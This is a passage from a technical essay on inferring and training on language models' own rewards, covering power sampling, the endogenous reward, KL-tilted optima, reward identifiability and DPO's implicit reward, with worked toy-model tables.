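Keeping a little of the entropy term avoids the collapse onto one text, and on some tasks it improves the answers. Karan and Du sampled from p⁴, which corresponds to λ = 0.25, on the MATH500 set of mathematics problems. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 49.6 percent correctly with ordinary sampling, 69.0 percent at a low token temperature and 74.8 percent with this whole-text sharpening. Reinforcement learning on similar problems brought it to 78.5 percent. An exponent of 4 did best among those they tried, and they caution that maximizing likelihood need not be best for reasoning.

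Whether further sharpening helps depends on the question. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, who call log p the model's "self-reward", write α for the exponent 1/λ and P for the probability of a correct response. They prove that

dP/dα = P(1 − P)δ

where δ is the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones, under the sharpened distribution. Sharpening helps as long as δ is positive. In the limit, everything depends on whether the most probable correct text beats the most probable wrong one. On one of their test questions accuracy peaked only at an exponent of 16, while another was already at 100 percent with an exponent of 2.

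More broadly, the link between probability and correctness is unreliable. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) compared eight ways of generating text on six benchmarks, using base and tuned models from the Qwen and Olmo families. Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable answers were usually more often correct, particularly for the tuned models. But on a test of instruction following, the base models' more probable answers were less often correct. Adjusting a method's settings to produce more probable text lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it.

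Users often sample several responses and take the majority answer. Sharpening can make that answer worse even while making correct texts more common. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that sharpening with an exponent of four lowered the score of this procedure in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. The forecast model shows how sharpening can make the majority answer wrong. Suppose we ask whether to expect heavy weather, and the right answer is no. The three mild forecasts have a total probability of 0.6, so most samples are right, although the single most probable text is wrong. Sharpening with λ = 0.5 lowers that total to 0.48, so most samples then predict heavy weather.

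## What happens when a model is trained on its own log-probability?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the toy model by reinforcement learning, using the logarithm of its original probabilities as the reward. If the model already maximized that reward in the sense used in training, training would not change it. Based on the previous two sections, we should expect the model to stay the same if the objective includes an entropy bonus of weight one, and to move toward its mode without a bonus.

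The bonus makes a difference from the first training step. Reinforcement learning samples responses and makes those that score above the current average more probable. The toy model's average log-probability is −1.03, so A scores 0.34 above the average, B 0.17 below it and C 0.58 below it. Without the bonus, training therefore makes A more probable. With the bonus, each response also receives minus the logarithm of its current probability, which at the start exactly cancels its reward. All three responses then score zero, so training doesn't change the model.

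Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive an approximate formula for how such a step changes the entropy of a single choice. Under a simplifying assumption, the change is proportional to

−Σ π(a)² A(a) L(a)

where A(a) is how far the reward for action a exceeds the average, and L(a) is how far its log-probability does. If the reward is the model's own log-probability, A and L are the same number. Their product is then a square, so entropy falls unless the model gives all its actions the same probability.

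### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers who fine-tune with reinforcement learning often use a KL penalty instead of an entropy bonus. Let p0 be the original model, which here serves both as the source of the reward and as the reference model, and let β be the weight of the penalty. The objective is

E_q[log p0] − β KL(q‖p0)

The divergence itself contains log p0, since KL(q‖p0) = −H(q) − E_q[log p0]. Substituting this gives

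(1 + β) E_q[log p0] + β H(q)

This is a reward of (1 + β) log p0 with an entropy bonus of weight β, so the best policy is proportional to the exponential of the reward divided by β:

q*(y) ∝ p0(y)^(1 + 1/β)

The general KL tilt, which multiplies p0 by the exponential of reward over β, gives the same answer.

| β | Exponent | Best policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.52, 0.29, 0.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 |
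| 1/3 | 4 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.996, 0.004, 0.00004 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻²³, 4 × 10⁻²³, 6 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

The exponent is above one for every finite β, so a penalty for departing from p0 never quite keeps the toy model at p0. The reward always pushes it toward a sharper version. The developer could keep the model at p0 by removing the reward and leaving only the penalty. Adding an entropy bonus of weight one is equivalent to this, since E_q[log p0] + H(q) = −KL(q‖p0).

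Probability concentrates on the mode much faster for long texts than for the three short completions. In the earlier example of 100 random digits, each with a 0.8 probability of being a one, the all-ones sequence had a probability of about one in five billion. An exponent of 4 raises that to 68 percent. At β = 0.01, a text that is 0.1 nats less probable than the mode gets 0.00004 times the mode's probability. But training starts at p0 and stops after a limited number of steps, so it can end far short of this optimum.

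### An experiment with a model's own reward

Li and colleagues came close to running this experiment. Their theory starts from the logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the reward that the best policy can expect afterwards, and a soft Q-value also counts future entropy bonuses. The best policy with an entropy bonus is a softmax of its soft Q-values. A language model is a softmax of its logits, so they read the logits as soft Q-values and work backwards to a reward for each token:

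r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here α is the weight on entropy, s is the text so far, s′ is the text with token a added, and V is the soft value of a text, which we can compute from the logits. When we add up the rewards for a whole response, the V terms cancel except for the prompt's, leaving α times the log-probability of the response, plus a constant. This cancellation is an instance of reward shaping, which the next section explains.

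Li and colleagues call this the endogenous reward and describe it as a powerful reward model already present in any language model trained on next-token prediction. They support this by proving that next-token training maximizes the same objective as an existing method for inferring rewards from demonstrations. But the proof doesn't require the demonstrations to be good. A model trained on nonsense would also have an endogenous reward, and it would favor nonsense. The claim that the reward is powerful therefore needs separate evidence, which they look for in three experiments.

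In the first, they used the reward to pick the better of two responses in RM-Bench, a test for reward models. The reward came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and picked the better response 70.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for the best of four trained reward models. The endogenous reward was well ahead on chat (84.7 against 69.5 percent) but behind on mathematics, code and safety. On the comparisons the benchmark classes as hard, it scored 49.4 percent, about chance, and the trained model scored 46.6 percent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also been instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from this result how much of the reward's accuracy came from next-token prediction on ordinary text.

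In another experiment, the prompt included a description of a professional domain. The endogenous reward agreed with academic preferences 76.9 percent of the time when the description was academic, but only 30.4 percent of the time when the same network was given the description for entertainment. Li and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, and it may be one for a developer. But because the reward changes with the prompt, it is hard to say that a model has a single reward inside it.

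Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, with rewards from a frozen copy of the same model and a KL coefficient of 0.01.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 49.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Minerva | 12.1 | 22.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| Average | 33.0 | 38.8 |

Training changed the model, so the model was not already optimal for the reward in the sense that training used. The model also got better at mathematics, which is a separate finding. In the one example Li and colleagues print, the original model writes Python code followed by wrong outputs, then stops at a limit on function calls without giving an answer. The trained model gives a short, correct solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from finishing answers rather than from better reasoning.

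The result is harder to interpret because the training reward was a discounted sum of log-probabilities, in which each token counted 5 percent less than the one before it. The first 60 tokens therefore carried about 95 percent of the weight, although responses could run to 1,024 tokens. The V terms also don't cancel under this discount, so the exponent of 101 describes the undiscounted objective, not the one used in training.

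The other detail is that Li and colleagues report no control run with random rewards, although Karan and Du cite work that trained models this way. The training procedure can sharpen a model by itself. For example, Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding log-probabilities to 16 bits during training makes it harder for improbable actions to gain probability, which lowers entropy. Without a random-reward run, we can't say how much of the 5.8-point gain came from the reward.

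### Where the proof drops the entropy bonus

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect improvement. They treat the source of the training text as an expert who maximizes some true reward plus an entropy bonus, which they need to recover a reward from the expert's probabilities. They then define the trained model as the policy with the highest expected reward, without the bonus, and compare it with the original model on expected reward alone. If they had kept the bonus throughout, the original model would have been the best policy for the recovered reward, and training would not have improved it.

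Suppose the toy model matches the expert perfectly, so that the recovered reward is the model's log-probability. Training on that reward without an entropy bonus produces a policy that always answers A. As the earlier comparison showed, this policy earns more reward than the toy model, so it seems to beat the expert. But it scores lower on reward plus entropy, which is what the expert was supposed to be maximizing.

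One reasonable defense of the switch is that people usually prefer better answers but sometimes make mistakes. The entropy bonus could then represent those mistakes, which we would want a trained model to leave out. This could well be true of arithmetic. It is less plausible for "Tomorrow will be", where the completions vary because the weather does, and a system that always forecasts dry weather has not corrected anyone's mistake. We can't tell the two cases apart from the mathematics alone.

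The theorem gives upper bounds on how far each model falls short of the expert. The bound is about H²ε for the original model and about Hε for the trained one, where H is the maximum response length and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. A smaller upper bound does not prove that the trained model is better in any particular case. More importantly, the "true reward" in the theorem is the logarithm of the expert's own probabilities, again up to shaping, so more common responses count as better. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel argued that even a perfect model of human text can have a bad mode, meaning that its single most probable response is bad, and this reward would be highest for that response.

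### Would a second round add anything?

Li and colleagues argue that a second round of extracting a reward from the trained policy and training on it would return the same policy. They reason that the policy is optimal for the reward it was trained on, so it is already optimal for the reward extracted from it.

But the original model was also optimal, in the entropy-regularized sense, for the reward extracted from it, and the first round still changed it. If the argument relied on that sense of optimality, it would imply that the first round does nothing either. The argument does hold if the first round reaches the unregularized optimum and the mode is unique, because the policy then gives a single response with certainty and another round cannot sharpen it.

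With a KL penalty, the first round stops short of that point. If the developer repeats the training, each time taking both the reward and the reference model from the newly trained policy, the exponent on the original probabilities after k rounds is (1 + 1/β)^k. At β = 1, the toy model's probability of answering A rises from 0.50 to 0.66, 0.87 and 0.98 over three rounds. At β = 0.01, a second round would not visibly change the toy model, but only if the first had reached its optimum. The trained Qwen model probably had not reached its optimum, since it still solved problems at a temperature of 0.6 and did not show the degenerate output that earlier searches for modes found.

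### Sharpening as a computational shortcut

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that training can help even when the reward contains nothing that was not already in the model, because the model is limited by computation. A model can quickly compute the probability of a given response, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every model. Training can do some of that search in advance, so that the model later produces high-probability responses directly. The paper calls this sharpening and studies it mainly with the log-probability reward. With a KL penalty, the optimum is the one derived above, and it approaches the mode as β goes to zero.

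Huang and colleagues' simplest method draws N responses and keeps the most probable one. With the forecast model from the previous section, five draws include "heavy rain" 89 percent of the time, while greedy decoding never finds it. They tested the method with N = 50 on six tasks and seven models, and it often beat greedy decoding. Fine-tuning models on the selected responses also helped in the cases they tried. They attribute one of the successes to the fact that Phi-3.5-Mini's correct answers to questions from the MATH dataset had noticeably higher log-probabilities than its incorrect ones.

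Fifty draws of a long text do not get close to the most probable one, which may be part of why the method works. For instance, the empty translation of the headline about Thailand had a probability of about one in 2,700, so fifty draws would include it less than 2 percent of the time. The method's success is evidence that mild sharpening helps, but we can learn little from it about the most probable text.

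Karan and Du obtained a sharpened distribution without training. Their exponent of 4 gives the same distribution as the exact optimum for the log-probability reward at β = 1/3. As the previous section reported, this improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by more than an ordinary low temperature did. But even the low temperature reached 69.0 percent, while the same base model reached 67.4 percent after Li and colleagues trained it. The prompts and settings differ between the two papers, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a lower sampling temperature might have produced much of the improvement that came from training.

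Karan and Du also found that the sampling method did better than reinforcement learning with checked answers on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training domain, and kept more variety across several responses to the same question. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a different sampler for the same distribution that is 7 to 40 times faster and was at least as accurate as the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Since two quite different samplers did about equally well, the gains probably come from the sharpened distribution rather than the details of one algorithm.

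However, the gains do not appear in every model and test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for US high-school students.

| Problems | Greedy | Sampling at temperature 0.6 | Power sampling, exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.11% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

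Power sampling beat ordinary sampling only on the smaller set, and it never clearly beat greedy decoding. It also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 percent, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 percent. These are the failures one would expect near a bad mode, and they appeared at an exponent of only 4.

### Training on confidence until it fails

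Other researchers reward a model for confidence in its final answer instead of for the probability of its whole text. A common method samples many solutions to a problem and rewards those that reach the majority answer, so no one has to supply the correct answer.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, each with two possible answers. It gives the right answer with probability 0.7 on 60 of them and 0.3 on the other 40, so its expected score is 54. Training on the majority answer makes it always give the answer it already favored, which raises the score to 60, where it stops. If the model favored the right answer on only 40 questions, the same training would lower its score from 46 to 40.

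*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports much the same pattern across many ways of measuring confidence. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means that nobody verifies the answers.) All the methods amplified preferences the model already had. They helped when its initial confidence matched correctness, but training eventually collapsed with every method, whatever the settings. How soon a model collapsed indicated how well it would respond to reinforcement learning.

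The score in the calculation above levels off at 60, so the calculation doesn't explain the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), accuracy rose at first and then fell rapidly. The majority answers had been getting less accurate before the drop, so the model was training on worse and worse labels. When the experimenters left out the questions with a wrong majority answer, which requires knowing the correct answers, performance stayed stable.

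But sharpening the answers to each question separately would never change the majority answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the problem to interactions between questions. Because a network uses the same parameters for all questions, making an answer more probable on one can make it more probable on others. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every question while its own measure of success keeps rising. Removing the part of the update that the questions share prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. Earlier experiments that the paper cites were stable with 128 or fewer training questions and regularly went wrong with 512 or more.

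The optimum derived earlier in this section would not give every problem the same answer, because it sharpens the answer to each prompt independently. The result also depends on whether the reward changes during training. Li and colleagues kept their reward model frozen, so the best response to each prompt stayed the same throughout. If the reward is instead the log-probability under the *current* model, the average reward is minus that model's entropy. Any model that always gives the same response to a given prompt then earns the maximum of zero, even if the response is wrong or the original model assigned it a very low probability.

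### What the gains depend on

The successful experiments all rely on more probable responses being better on the task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear in advance whether any reward derived from the model will favor better responses. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that the endogenous reward measures how likely a response is, not whether its reasoning is sound. Their alternative keeps only the sampled solutions that pass a final check, then rewards steps that fit the consensus among them. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5 to 14.2 percent above that of standard endogenous rewards. The check adds information about correctness that the log-probabilities may not contain.

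The gains do not follow from the identity. Suppose a model has learned from a forum where most people get a certain kind of problem wrong in the same way. The model is the unique optimum for its own log-probability plus entropy, just as a model that had learned from a good mathematician would be. Its endogenous reward exists and the formula for the KL-penalized optimum holds, but training on that reward would make its answers to those problems worse. Li and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for false or harmful outputs that fit the patterns it has learned, and they suggest occasional correction by people or by fixed rules.

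The improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is therefore evidence about that model and those mathematics problems. It suggests that the model's more probable solutions tended to be better. This could have been false, and researchers can check it by comparing the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers.

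## How many different rewards fit one language model?

Once we choose the weight on the entropy bonus, a model's probabilities determine its reward for whole texts, up to a constant for each prompt. If each token can earn its own reward, however, infinitely many rewards fit the same model. Cao and colleagues describe all of them with one formula. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state s. Exactly one reward then makes π optimal and gives each state the value v(s):

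f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

The value of a state is the expected total of rewards and entropy bonuses from that state onwards under the optimal policy. Here s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

The term λ log π(a | s) gives more probable actions a higher reward. The last term subtracts the value of the state that the action leads to, because the agent will receive that value later. The term v(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice there.

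An optimal agent scores an action by its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, γ E[v(s′)]. Adding this value cancels the last term of the reward formula and leaves a score of λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The optimal policy is proportional to exp(score/λ), which equals π(a | s) exp(v(s)/λ). The factor exp(v(s)/λ) is the same for every action, so normalizing removes it and leaves π(a | s), which proves that π is optimal.

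Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so a policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. The remaining n numbers, the values v(s), are free. The toy model has two unfinished texts, the prompt alone and the prompt followed by "mostly", and two possible tokens after each. Its policy therefore has two independent numbers, 0.8 and 0.625, while its reward has four.

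In a real model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the probabilities supply all but one of every 32,000 numbers. The missing number determines how much of the reward comes now and how much comes later, so the ambiguity matters more than this count makes it look.

### Reward at every token or at the end

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) apply this framework to text in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. The state is again the text so far, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). Cao and colleagues state their theorem for discount factors below one, but they derive the same formula for tasks of limited length, where the final reward sets the value of the final states. Suppose finished texts earn no further reward, so their value is zero.

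Setting v to zero everywhere gives each token a reward equal to its log-probability. Setting v to the log-probability of the text so far gives every token a reward of zero except the last, whose reward is the log-probability of the whole text. We could also choose v arbitrarily, for instance by setting it to 5 for the text that ends in "mostly". The table shows all three rewards for the toy model, with λ = 1.

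| Token | Reward at every token (v = 0) | Reward at the end (v = log-probability so far) | Delayed reward (v = 5 after "mostly") |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mostly" | −0.22 | 0 | −5.22 |
| "cold" | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| "dry" after "mostly" | −0.47 | −0.69 | 4.53 |
| "wet" after "mostly" | −0.98 | −1.20 | 4.02 |

Each whole text has the same total in every column: −0.69 for A, −1.20 for B and −1.61 for C. The totals match because the formula subtracts the value of each unfinished text at one token and adds it back at the next. Only the value of the prompt remains, and it is zero in all three columns.

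The three rewards suggest very different accounts of how the model chooses. With a reward at every token, an agent can look only one step ahead and still start with "mostly" 80 percent of the time, because every later state has the same value. With all the reward at the end, a short-sighted agent would start with "mostly" 83 percent of the time, and only an agent that takes the later tokens into account would do so 80 percent of the time. With the delayed reward, a short-sighted agent would avoid the immediate penalty for "mostly" and choose it less than 3 percent of the time, while a far-sighted one would choose it 80 percent of the time because of the large reward that follows.

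A far-sighted agent therefore produces the toy model's probabilities under all three rewards, and a short-sighted agent also produces them under the per-token reward. Someone who sees only the probabilities can't tell whether the model plans. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods for inferring rewards treat v as constant, which implicitly assumes a short-sighted agent. That assumption is harmless if the aim is only to reproduce the behavior, but it isn't evidence that the agent is short-sighted.

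In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that training on next tokens is "myopic" and leads to failures of planning. Blondel and colleagues reply that a model that reached the optimum of this training would already take the future into account, because each next-token probability is a sum over all the ways the text could continue. In the toy model, the probability of "mostly" is 0.8 because its two continuations have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. Blondel and colleagues tested the idea on artificial languages small enough that they could sum over every text exactly. A network trained on next tokens and a network trained to score whole texts reached the same minimum loss. They think planning failures come from the difficulty of reaching the optimum, not from a flaw in the objective.

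This reply is convincing about what the probabilities contain, but it doesn't establish how a network computes them. A lookup table with 0.8 written in it gives the right probability without any planning. Computing the same number from end-of-text rewards means summing over every possible continuation, and the computation required grows exponentially with length. If a network looks ahead, it must use shortcuts, and researchers would have to look for those inside the network.

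### Reward shaping

Designers of reinforcement learning systems make practical use of the same freedom. They often add rewards for partial progress so that a system learns faster, but a badly chosen extra reward can change which behavior is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of addition, called potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. The designer assigns each state s a number Υ(s), called its potential, and adds γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the system loses on leaving a state whatever it gained by entering it.

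In Cao and colleagues' formula, v is the potential with its sign reversed. For example, shaping turns the per-token reward in the table into the end-of-text reward by adding 0.22 for "mostly" and subtracting 0.22 for "dry" and "wet".

Cao and colleagues prove that their formula covers every reward that fits when the policy is optimized with an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, other rewards fit too. If an optimal policy never takes some action, for instance, we can lower the reward for that action by any amount and the policy stays optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

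Shaping also explains the cancellation in the reward that Li and colleagues extracted from a model's logits. They calculated v from the logits themselves, so their token rewards depend on more than the model's probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit after "mostly" leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax cancels it, but raises the value of that state by 5. This would change the per-token reward in the table into the delayed reward. Next-token training does not determine such constants, since its objective depends only on the probabilities. Two networks could therefore give identical probabilities to every text and still have different token rewards by this method. The undiscounted totals for two responses to the same prompt would differ by the same amount in both networks, so comparisons of whole responses are not affected.

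Even a full record of training may not reveal which reward a system was trained on. Several reinforcement learning algorithms store an estimate of each action's value and update it as they learn. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two such learners. One receives extra "shaping" rewards computed from a potential function, which assigns a number to each state. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts with value estimates based on the same function. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behavior is indistinguishable. An observer therefore cannot work out such a learner's reward without knowing its starting estimates.

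### The zero reward

Without an entropy bonus, a constant reward such as zero fits every policy, so a method for inferring rewards needs some way to exclude it. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell approached this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) by first describing all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, then choosing the one under which the policy outperforms its alternatives by the widest margin.

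This works for a deterministic policy, but not for a model that samples. The only plain rewards that fit such a model give every text the same total, so no policy beats any other. An entropy bonus excludes the zero reward for the toy model, but v is still free. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares rule to choose one reward from the resulting family, and they say that this selects a standard representative and does not remove the ambiguity. Such a rule is useful for comparing results between studies, but it gives no reason to think that the system was pursuing the selected reward.

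### The decision rule is also a choice

So far, we have assumed that the agent maximizes reward plus entropy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens if we don't know how the agent chooses. They study people, whose systematic mistakes can keep them from doing what best serves their preferences. They split behavior into a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. They prove in one line that every reward fits every policy under some planner, since we can pick a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

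They give three pairs that fit any deterministic policy:

- The planner ignores the reward, and the reward is zero.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for what the agent does and 0 for everything else.
- The planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for what the agent does and 0 for everything else.

The toy model chooses at random, but similar pairs fit it.

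| Decision rule | Rewards for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Maximize reward plus entropy | −0.69, −1.20, −1.61 |
| Minimize reward minus entropy | 0.69, 1.20, 1.61 |
| Choose each text in proportion to its reward | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Maximize reward, and break ties with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Use the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 whatever the reward | any three numbers |

Maximizing a reward and minimizing its negation are different hypotheses, unless "reward" simply means whatever the system maximizes. The difference matters to someone who wants to use the inferred reward, for example to build an assistant that helps a person get what they want. In the table, the maximizer's highest reward is for A and the minimizer's is for C, so an assistant that relied on the wrong pair would deliver the worst outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that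 whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward, there is some possible reward for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Nobody seriously believes that people act to minimize their reward. If someone misses a goal they could have reached, we don't usually infer that they wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that when we judge what other people want, we rely on shared assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that we could not have learned these assumptions from behavior alone. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations cannot replace them.

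People agree much less about what counts as a mistake for a language model. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for a battle, and most websites give the same wrong year. One reader might say the model aims at the truth and got this question wrong. Another might say it aims to predict what people write and got it right. Both descriptions fit the answer because each pairs a different reward with a different view of how well the model pursues it.

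### Observing the same reward in two settings

Cao and colleagues prove that a second set of observations can remove most of the freedom in v. Suppose two agents both maximize reward plus entropy with a known weight, but differ in their discount factors or in the effects of their actions. If the two settings are different enough, either the behavior determines a shared reward up to a constant, or no single reward fits both agents. The claim that they share a reward can therefore turn out to be false.

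An agent would behave the same way under all three rewards in the earlier table at γ = 1, but at γ = 0.5 it would start with "mostly" 80 percent of the time under the per-token reward, 82 percent under the end-of-text reward and 25 percent under the delayed reward. The lower discount factor gives less weight to rewards that come after "mostly", so the agent's behavior depends on when the reward arrives.

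Cao and colleagues call two settings "different enough" if the equation

w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. The tildes mark quantities in the second setting. If the equation has other solutions, we can change the values in both settings at once in a way that leaves both agents' behavior the same. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into an equivalent test that is easier to check. It uses a matrix built from the discount factors and the probabilities of moving between states. With n states, the reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1.

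Text does not easily pass this test. If each finished text is a separate state that might go on earning reward, two discount factors are not enough to identify the reward, because each text has only one predecessor and too few equations connect the values. This problem does not arise in the toy calculation, where finished texts earn nothing more, but even there the value of the prompt is undetermined. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be identified from any number of agents if part of the state changes, or stays the same, regardless of what the agents do. The prompt is such a part, since nothing the model writes can alter it. We could therefore learn how the model's reward ranks two answers to a question about the weather, but not whether it is higher for questions about the weather than for questions about sport.

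Cao and colleagues describe another method that needs only one agent. If a task has a fixed length and the reward for an action doesn't depend on when the agent takes it, the agent may act differently near the end, and the difference can reveal the reward. This method doesn't work for a single response, because the agent must be able to return to earlier states and a growing text never does.

Small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the reward if the two settings are too similar. In the toy example, distinguishing 80 percent from 82 percent with reasonable confidence would take roughly 2,000 samples. Anyone who can read the probabilities directly from the network doesn't need to estimate them. But a finished language model has no discount factor to adjust, so the second setting would have to come from changing what happens after the model's tokens.

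All these results assume that we know the agent's decision rule. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing an agent in more environments does not remove the ambiguity that comes from not knowing how rational it is. An agent that minimizes the negated reward behaves exactly like one that maximizes the original reward, at every discount factor and in every environment, so we cannot tell them apart by varying either.

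## Does fine-tuning give the ascribed reward more content?

When a developer fine-tunes a model by reinforcement learning, the reward exists before the tuned model does. That reward seems to be a better basis for saying what the model maximizes than one calculated afterwards from the model's probabilities. Whether it is better depends on which reward we ascribe to the model, the one the developer chose or a new one calculated from the finished model.

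The usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference model p0:

E_q[r] − β KL(q‖p0)

Let Z be the sum of p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and let p*(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Then r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p0(y)) + β log Z. When we substitute this into the objective, p0 cancels and leaves

β log Z − β KL(q‖p*)

As with the entropy bonus, p* is therefore the unique optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this solution, the KL tilt, as preserving the base policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward.

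For the grader who gives B a reward of 1 and the other completions 0, with β set to 1, we multiply B's probability of 0.3 by e, which gives 0.82, and leave the other probabilities at 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing by the total of 1.52 gives 0.54 for B, and 0.33 and 0.13 for the others.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL from the toy model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL tilt (0.33, 0.54, 0.13) | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
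| The toy model (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned version (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Always B (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.20 | −0.20 |

A and C earn the same reward, so they keep their original ratio of five to two.

### Reading the reward back

The formula for r can also recover the grader's rewards from the tilted model. For that model, log(q/p0) is −0.42 for A, 0.58 for B and −0.42 for C. Adding log Z, which is 0.42, gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 0. Someone who doesn't know Z can still recover the rewards up to an additive constant for each prompt.

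*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a training method. Developers had usually asked people which of two responses was better, trained a separate reward model to predict the answers, and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model on the predicted rewards. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If B had a reward of 1 and A had a reward of 0, people would prefer B 73 percent of the time.

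Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so log Z cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore replaces the reward with β log(q/p0) and adjusts the language model itself until this quantity predicts people's choices. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the language model during training. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a standard reinforcement learning method.

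The quantity β log(q/p0) is the model's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward, up to a constant for each prompt, is the implicit reward of some model.

### A reward for every change

The converse is also true, so the objection returns. If a model q gives zero probability wherever p0 does, tilting p0 by the reward β log(q/p0) multiplies each p0(y) by q(y)/p0(y), which gives q(y). So any such q is the unique optimum for its implicit reward, however q was produced.

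Suppose someone adds random noise to the toy model's weights, and its probabilities change to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. At β = 1, its implicit rewards are −0.11, 0.15 and 0. These rewards look as if a developer had mildly rewarded forecasts of wet weather, even though the change came from noise and involved no reward.

Language models meet the condition about zero probabilities, but very small probabilities still cause problems in practice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) warns that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the reference model's probability is small and undefined where it is zero.

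The implicit reward also depends on the choice of reference model. If p0 gives each of n responses the same probability, then KL(q‖p0) = log n − H(q). The penalty is then an entropy bonus, apart from a constant, and the implicit reward is β log q plus a constant, as in the original identity. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, likewise note that minimizing the divergence from a uniform distribution maximizes entropy. (They limit the length of texts, without which no uniform distribution would exist.) If p0 is instead the model itself, the ratio is one everywhere and the implicit reward is zero. Here is the toy model's implicit reward at β = 1 for three reference models:

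| Reference model | Implicit reward for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.41, −0.11, −0.51 |
| The toy model itself | 0, 0, 0 |
| Fine-tuned version (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | −0.47, 1.10, 0.69 |

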